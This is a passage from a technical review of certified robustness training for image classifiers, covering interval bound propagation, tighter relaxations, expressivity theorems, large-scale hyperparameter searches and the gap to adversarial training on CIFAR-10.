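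IBP training pushes a network towards tighter bounds because they let it shrink its intervals while changing its function less. Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. They isolate the part of the IBP loss that comes from the perturbation, defined as the loss at radius ε minus the loss at radius zero. Under their assumptions, a small gradient step that lowers this part does not lower the tightness.

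The theorem makes the strong assumptions that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that the exact radii respond much less to changes in the weights than IBP's radii do. It also leaves out the loss at radius zero, which may favour looser networks. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect tightness to rise, but doesn't guarantee that it rises over a whole training run.

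### Tightness in trained ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the exact output range takes too long to compute, so the paper uses a local version of tightness. This version holds each ReLU in its current state and compares how fast the two intervals grow as ε rises from zero. On a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05, the estimate differed from the exact value by at most about 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at ε = 0.1. It does not account for unstable ReLUs, so it may be less reliable for networks with many of them.

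The next table gives results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R adds them to adversarial training as a weak penalty, and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from the papers that introduced those methods.

| Training | ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2% | – | 0.001 |
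| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 8/255, IBP's bounds are almost exact on the IBP-trained network, but its clean accuracy is 27 points lower than that of the PGD-trained network. At 2/255, IBP training has the lowest certified accuracy of the four certified methods. COLT's is 9.4 points higher, although IBP's intervals on the COLT-trained network are about a hundred times too wide. A network can therefore be provably robust without high tightness if a stronger verifier checks it after training. At 8/255, however,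 the two methods with the highest tightness also certify the most images.

The methods differ in more than their effect on tightness, so the table cannot establish a cause. A cleaner test uses SABR alone and varies only the size of its box. On CNN7 at 2/255, shrinking the box lowered tightness and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until the box had 40% of the full radius and tightness was about 0.5. Shrinking it further did not improve certified accuracy.

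The experiments on width and depth are harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues trained networks with IBP at 2/255 and measured certified accuracy on the training images, which shows how well a network fits its objective. Widening CNN7 to up to 16 times its usual width steadily improved the fit, with diminishing returns. Adding layers improved the fit only up to seven layers, after which the fit worsened and tightness rose. They attribute the decline to stronger regularisation, meaning that training restricts deeper networks more.

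The objective alone cannot explain that decline if the extra layers can pass their inputs on unchanged. An identity layer followed by a ReLU does not change IBP's intervals, because the previous ReLU has already made them non-negative. A 13-layer network could therefore match the seven-layer one exactly, with the same certified loss. If it fits the training images less well, the most likely reason is that the optimiser did not find those weights. The high tightness of the deeper networks may thus result from the training process as well as the objective.

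Doubling CNN7's width changed IBP's certified accuracy on test images from 55.85% to 56.18% at 2/255 and from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255. The drop at 8/255 contradicts the paper's statement that extra width helped in every setting. Both changes are small, so extra width relaxes the restriction only slightly in practice.

### Do linear relaxations restrict the network too?

Tighter relaxations often do better than IBP at a radius of 2/255, but not at 8/255 or on MNIST at 0.3, so looseness is not the only problem. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear relaxations over-regularise the network at large ε, which would explain the difference.

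Their evidence is that a weight norm, the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit, kept growing under CROWN-IBP but not under CAP. IBP multiplies interval widths by the same kind of sum, so one might expect a method that uses IBP bounds to keep this norm smaller. Its growth suggests that CROWN-IBP training controls its bounds in some other way, perhaps by switching units off or arranging the signs of the weights. Tightness, which does not depend on the scale of the weights, would capture that kind of restriction, but a norm does not.

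Small weights could result from the objective or from the optimiser. Perhaps the CAP loss at large ε is lowest when the weights are small, much as a large enough ε makes zero weights optimal for a linear classifier. Or better solutions with larger weights may exist, and training may shrink the weights because that is the easiest way to lower a rough loss. The weight norm would be small in both cases, so measuring it doesn't distinguish them. The conjecture is an alternative to the landscape explanation only in the first case, because in the second the rough landscape causes the small weights.

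Testing other networks under the CAP bound could help decide between them. Zhang and colleagues did this with networks trained with IBP. The table lists the networks' verified errors.

| Dataset and ε | Verified with IBP | Verified with CROWN | Verified with CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
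| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At large radii, the IBP-trained weights perform very poorly under CAP, so they are not a better solution that CAP training failed to find. Jovanović and colleagues also found no better weights for DeepZ, which is the same relaxation as CAP, although they did for CROWN and hBox. Over-regularisation by the objective therefore remains a possible explanation for CAP's results.

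Balauca and colleagues suspected the opposite problem in CROWN, that it regularises too little at large ε. The two suspicions concern different relaxations, so both could be right. But "regularisation" is too vague to explain the results unless it is tied to a measured quantity, such as a norm, the number of unstable units or tightness.

### What certifiable networks can represent

Representation theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, regardless of whether training would find them. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved the approximation theorem mentioned in the first section. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on every box in that region.

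Networks that compute the same function can have different IBP bounds. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both equal 1 for x ≤ 0, fall to 0 at x = 1 and stay there. For x between 0 and 2, IBP bounds the first between −1 and 2, but it gives the exact range, 0 to 1, for the second because the outer ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The proof uses the same idea. It divides the function being approximated into thin horizontal slices and builds each slice from small bumps whose IBP bounds stay within a fixed range, so only a few slices contribute to the error.

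A large enough network can bring the IBP loss as close as desired to the worst-case loss of any continuous classifier. The restriction that Mao and colleagues attribute to IBP's looseness therefore applies only to networks of a given size.

The required size may be enormous. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to other common activation functions, but their construction, like the original, grows exponentially with the size of the region it covers. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general method can build such networks. Even starting from a robust network, finding an equivalent one that IBP can certify is hard in the worst case. That result is about arbitrary functions, and image classification may be easier.

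Other theorems establish limits that hold for networks of any size. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the middle one has a different label from the others. No single ReLU network lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, because a suitable network exists for any one radius below 1, even 0.99.

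Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive, because it applies at a single radius. If points with alternating labels lie 2 apart, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them. At α = 0.1, the limit applies from 25 points onwards, however wide the layer is. Without the requirement of an IBP proof, a network with one hidden layer can robustly classify any number of these points. In this case the objective excludes good solutions, and only adding layers can avoid the limit.

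In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network whose bounds are exact on every box. The relaxations they compared include the triangle relaxation, which uses both of CROWN's lower lines at once and is the tightest possible when treating each ReLU separately.

| Bounds | Functions of one input | Functions of several inputs |
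|---|---|---|
| IBP | Monotone, but not all convex | Not even max(x, y) |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | Monotone or convex | Not even max(x, y) |
| Triangle | Monotone or convex | Not even max(x, y) |
| Multi-neuron | All | All |

The natural network for max(x, y), which is y + ReLU(x − y), shows the failure when both inputs are between 0 and 1. The upper line for the ReLU is (x − y)/2 + 1/2, so the upper bound for the network is (x + y)/2 + 1/2. At x = y = 1 this bound is 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. The theorem shows that no other finite ReLU network for max(x, y) avoids the problem on every box.

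The entry for multi-neuron relaxations with several inputs comes from the paper by Mao and colleagues on those relaxations, mentioned in the previous section. They proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some network for which a relaxation of this kind is exact. But the network has to be chosen to suit the relaxation, because for other networks the error can be arbitrarily large, even when the relaxation treats all the neurons in each layer jointly.

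A tighter relaxation can also be exact for many more networks. A convex function of one input with n linear pieces has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ one-layer representations of a standard form, because each of its n − 1 ReLUs can be active on either side of its breakpoint. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, whereas CROWN with its lower line fixed at 0 is exact for only one network of a similar form. Baader and colleagues infer that tighter relaxations could produce better networks if the optimisation problems were overcome. This remains a hypothesis, since certification needs only a positive margin at one radius, not exact bounds on every box.

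### Training on less than the full bound

If the full IBP loss restricts the network too much, training can use a weaker version of the loss, and a stronger verifier can prove robustness afterwards. SABR does this by applying IBP to a smaller box. It runs an attack and places a box of radius λε near the adversarial example it finds, keeping the box inside the allowed region. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives adversarial training.

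In the toy network with a = 1, ε = 0.4 and λ = 0.25, the small box has a radius of 0.1. If the attack finds the true worst input, −0.4, the box runs from −0.4 to −0.2. The right-hand ReLU is off throughout the box, and IBP gives a margin of 0.1, the true minimum. If the attack gets stuck at 0.1, the box runs from 0 to 0.2 and IBP overestimates the margin as 0.3, so the loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Tightness after training depended mainly on the radius of the small box, λε, and much less on ε.

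MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives its loss less weight:

α × certified loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

Suppose that training could end at either of two networks. On a given image, network A has a margin of 2 under attack and an IBP bound of −1. Network B has a margin of 0.8 under attack and an IBP bound of 0.6. Their losses are:

| α | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (adversarial loss only) | 0.13 | 0.37 |
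| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 1 (certified loss only) | 1.31 | 0.44 |

Training on the mixture selects A when α is below about 0.22 and B when α is above that. A is the better choice if a stronger verifier can prove it robust, but its true worst-case margin could be anywhere between −1 and 2. If that margin is negative, training with a small α has selected a network that an attacker can fool.

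The certified loss still has considerable influence when α is small, because cross-entropy is steeper where the margin is low. For network A at α = 0.1, the slope of the certified term with respect to its margin is 0.1 × 0.73, and that of the adversarial term is 0.9 × 0.12. The certified term therefore contributes about 40% of the combined slope, despite its weight of 10%.

Other methods combine the two kinds of loss in different places. TAPS, for example, uses IBP in the first layers and an attack in the rest of the network.

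The gains from these methods are good evidence that the full IBP loss is a poor objective at small radii. In the four-layer comparison at 2/255, SABR raised clean accuracy by 12.6 points and certified accuracy by 6.4 over IBP. The architecture was the same, so the network could represent a better solution than the one IBP training found. SABR's network also had lower tightness, at 0.182 compared with 0.803. It probably has a higher IBP loss than the IBP-trained network, in which case perfectly minimising that loss would not have produced it. Evaluating the full IBP loss at SABR's weights would show whether the loss is higher.

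Part of the gain may still come from easier optimisation. At initialisation, a box with λ = 0.4 gives intervals 40% as wide as the full box. A small α reduces the influence of the steep certified loss early in training. Both methods also use an attack, which can make the loss jump. Mao and colleagues did not measure how these changes affect the loss landscape.

At 8/255, SABR's clean accuracy was 6.0 points higher than IBP's, but its certified accuracy was only 0.2 points higher, so weakening the bound did little for provable robustness at that radius. We also can't infer from the gains at either radius how well tighter relaxations would do with a better optimiser, because SABR and MTL-IBP avoid the difficulty of optimising them by continuing to use IBP.

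## Final accuracy after careful tuning

In many of the comparisons so far, the researchers chose each method's settings by hand. A method can do badly in such a comparison because its loss is hard to optimise, or because nobody found a good learning rate for it. Kaulen and colleagues used the same automated search to choose settings for four certified methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) and compared the results. They did not include adversarial training.

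### One search for every method

Researchers differ in how much clean accuracy they would give up for certified accuracy, so a single pair of figures can't show which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if the search found no other network that is at least as accurate on both measures and more accurate on at least one.

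For each method, dataset and radius, the search tested 300 settings in three runs of 100, all with CNN7 in the main experiments. Each run began with ten random settings. A statistical model then predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search trained a network with the setting predicted to extend the front most. The search varied the learning rate, three variants of the Adam optimiser, the lengths of the warm-up and ramp-up, the regularisation weights, the training radius and each method's own weights, such as κ.

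Completely verifying every network would have taken too long, so the search relied on certificates from IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues then ran αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, on networks from the resulting fronts, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified accuracies from the search and from αβ-CROWN gave similar rankings of these networks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 for every training method. At 2/255, the correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better MTL-IBP networks.

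### Accuracy before and after the search

Mao and colleagues had already tuned the same methods on CNN7 for their benchmark, searching a grid of settings for high certified accuracy. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of the network with the highest certified accuracy on each of Kaulen and colleagues' fronts. All figures are percentages.

| Radius and method | Clean, Mao and colleagues | Certified, Mao and colleagues | Clean, Kaulen and colleagues | Certified, Kaulen and colleagues |
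|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| 2/255, SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 79.90 | 64.49 |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.10 | 64.61 |
| 8/255, IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 49.73 | 34.78 |
| 8/255, SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 51.87 | 35.74 |

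At 8/255, the four methods finish within one percentage point of each other in certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues had found nearly the same, with five of their six certified methods between 35.11% and 35.41% and only CROWN-IBP clearly behind. MTL-IBP's lead over plain IBP is now 0.39 points. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw across three training runs with different random seeds.

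The methods also fail on many of the same images. At 8/255, all six of Mao and colleagues' certified networks failed to certify the same 5,206 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. This suggests that the methods share a limit. But all six use IBP bounds, the same architecture and the same data, and some images are hard for any classifier, so the overlap does not show what that limit is.

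The order changes for users who want higher clean accuracy at 8/255. IBP reached 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP reached 61.43% and 28.72%. The SABR network with the highest clean accuracy reached 59.12% and 28.68%, so CROWN-IBP beat it on both measures. The search space may have contributed, because IBP and CROWN-IBP could mix in the clean loss through κ, while SABR and MTL-IBP could not. It also limited SABR's small box to half the training radius, although Mao and colleagues' best SABR network at 8/255 used 70%. The SABR network in the table used exactly half, so a wider range might have improved it.

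At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP still certify about 8.5 points more than IBP after tuning. Tuning did not change IBP's certified accuracy, so poor settings are unlikely to explain its deficit at this radius.

CROWN-IBP improved most on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues describe its gain at 2/255 as nearly 6% in clean accuracy over the best earlier results. In their table, the gain over Zhang and colleagues' figures is 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 5.9 in certified accuracy. Another network on the front matches the 57.11% certified accuracy that Mao and colleagues reported, and its clean accuracy is 77.69% instead of 67.60%. Tuning may not explain the whole improvement, because Zhang and colleagues used a different architecture and Mao and colleagues used loss fusion. Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it.

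Unequal tuning distorted the ranking most on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where MTL-IBP certified 6.8 percentage points more than SABR in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. The search improved both methods and reduced the lead to 1.8 points (30.67% against 28.86%). On MNIST at 0.3, the best published results for newer methods had been 0.52 points above IBP's. Mao and colleagues' tuning reduced that lead to 0.15 points, and IBP was slightly ahead in Kaulen and colleagues' results, at 94.00%.

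Differences in code can matter even more than settings. Mao and colleagues found that earlier implementations handled batch normalization inconsistently within a training step. With identical settings on the smaller CNN5, IBP certified 92.88% of images in their code and 81.81% in an earlier implementation. They had chosen the settings using their own code, which favours it, but the 11-point gap is larger than most differences between methods.

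### The settings behind the best networks

For IBP and CROWN-IBP, κ was among the most important settings in every experiment, measured by the share of the variation in predicted accuracy that each setting accounts for. Recent work had mostly dropped κ and trained on the certified loss alone, which Kaulen and colleagues consider a mistake.

The next table shows the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10. Some final values of κ in the published lists exceed the starting values, which the search did not allow. They make sense as multipliers of the starting value, which is how the search defined them, so the table shows them converted to actual values of κ.

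| Radius and method | Clean | Certified | κ, start to end | Final β | Ramp-up epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 75.26% | 54.29% | 0.98 to 0.89 | – | 89 of 160 |
| 2/255, IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 0.26 to 0.18 | – | 75 of 160 |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 79.49% | 54.13% | 1.00 to 0.96 | 0.87 | 54 of 160 |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 0.85 to 0.63 | 1.00 | 74 of 160 |
| 8/255, IBP | 62.20% | 28.33% | 0.96 to 0.72 | – | 148 of 260 |
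| 8/255, IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% | 0.71 to 0.46 | – | 163 of 260 |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 61.43% | 28.72% | 1.00 to 0.84 | 0.06 | 162 of 260 |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 49.73% | 34.78% | 0.94 to 0.56 | 0.00 | 123 of 260 |

The IBP network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 finished training with 46% of the weight on the clean loss. In the toy network with weight a, the clean margin is 0.5 for every value of a, so this κ would leave the pressure to shrink a at 54% of its full strength. The mixed loss is also no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Tuning κ therefore changes the objective, so a gain from tuning does not show that the optimiser had previously failed.

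These weights may also explain why the methods reach such similar final accuracy at 8/255. The MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with a weight of 0.49 on the certified loss, compared with 0.54 for IBP. The two objectives therefore differ mainly in where the remaining weight goes, which is to attacked images in MTL-IBP and clean images in IBP. At 2/255, the certified loss in MTL-IBP had a weight of only 0.002, so training was close to adversarial training. Raising κ in IBP cannot achieve the same effect, because it puts more weight on the clean loss, which does not directly train the network to be robust.

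For CROWN-IBP, the search set β at or near 1 for a radius of 2/255 and close to 0 for 8/255. The search did not start from an earlier schedule, and its result agrees with Lee and colleagues' comparison on their deeper network. Better settings therefore did not make tight bounds preferable at the larger radius. This pattern fits both the landscape explanation and over-regularisation by linear relaxations.

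The search found no single schedule that suited every method. For IBP at 8/255, the ramp-up took up to 63% of training, compared with half in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. SABR did better with longer ramp-ups on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on TinyImageNet. Earlier work had used at most one warm-up epoch. Kaulen and colleagues attribute MTL-IBP's better results at 2/255 to using four or five warm-up epochs, but the CROWN-IBP networks at both ends of the 8/255 front were trained without any.

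IBP also needed fewer updates than earlier schedules used. Kaulen and colleagues trained for 260 epochs with batches of 512 images, or about 25,000 updates. Mao and colleagues trained for 240 epochs with batches of 128, or about 94,000 updates, and reached practically the same certified accuracy with IBP. Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that larger batches reduced accuracy, so their results may still be slightly below what the methods can reach.

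The search covers only methods that use IBP bounds, so it leaves out CAP, full CROWN and smoothed losses. It limits how much of the difference between the tested methods could come from poor settings, at least within the ranges searched. These results do not measure the loss landscape or test whether a smoother loss trains better.

Mao and colleagues compared certified with adversarial training on what they call loss fragmentation. They estimated the share of ReLUs that switch on or off when an image changes within ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share was about three times as high after training with EDAC, a recent adversarial method, as after IBP training. Fewer switches make a finished network easier to attack and to verify. But the share measures the effect of changing the input, not how the loss changes when an optimiser moves the weights.

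### Choosing settings on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test set, as Mao and colleagues and others had done. This inflates the results, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. If 20 settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score would be about 0.9 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the whole spread between methods at 8/255.

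To check whether tuning on the test set had inflated accuracy, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images set aside for choosing settings. Tuning on the test set gave strictly better fronts for every method at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated accuracy on new images, but they show the difference only in plots, without quantifying it.

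Some of the lower accuracy may come from having less training data. Setting images aside leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, and the paper does not say whether the final networks trained on all 50,000. Inflation matters less for comparisons within the study than for the absolute figures, because every method had the same number of trials.

### The gap to adversarial training

In published results, the gap between adversarial and certified training appears far larger than the gap between any two certified methods. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, at a perturbation size of 8/255. The most robust, a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 or earlier, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

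In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) reported 41.78% certified accuracy at the same radius, with 54.75% clean accuracy. The certified accuracy is six points above the best IBP-based result in the first table. Instead of IBP training, their network, SortNet, uses layers that limit how much a change in the input can change the output, so a large enough lead for the top score proves robustness.

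The difference between the two records is 33.5 points, but most of it disappears when the architecture and training data are the same. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with both kinds of method at 8/255:

| Training of CNN7 | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

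MTL-IBP certifies almost as many images as the PGD-trained network classifies correctly under attack. EDAC's adversarial accuracy is seven points higher than MTL-IBP's certified accuracy, but almost 33 points below the record for adversarial training. The difficulty of optimising a certified loss cannot explain the larger gap, because EDAC and the record-holding network were both trained adversarially.

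Final accuracy after careful tuning probably depends largely on network size and data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted formulas that predict adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the scale of training and the quality of generated images. The predictions level off near 90%, partly because an attack can change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

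Generated images help certified training too. Altstidl and colleagues added up to ten million images generated by a model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. The best certified accuracy in their SortNet runs rose from 39.72% to 41.78%. In the longer runs without dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training, it rose by 5.3 points. They did not test IBP-based methods, so how much those would gain from the same data is unknown.

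The verifier also affects the comparison, mainly for networks whose training did not make IBP's bounds tight. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 0.62% with IBP, 23.31% with CROWN-IBP and 64.41% with a complete verifier. The IBP-trained network reaches 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99% with the same verifiers, so it looks better with the first two and worse with the third. At 8/255, a better verifier could add less than one point to any of the certified networks in Mao and colleagues' benchmark, because attacks already succeed on nearly all the images that remain unproved. The RobustBench record of 75.28% is accuracy under attack and has not been certified.

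The difference in objective shows most clearly in clean accuracy. CNN7 reaches 91.27% with ordinary training. Clean accuracy is 12 points lower with EDAC and 37 points lower with MTL-IBP, for the same architecture and radius. Bunzel found an average drop of 7.6 points for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with ordinary training of the same or a similar architecture. Part of MTL-IBP's larger drop may come from optimisation and part from the high weight on the restrictive IBP bound.
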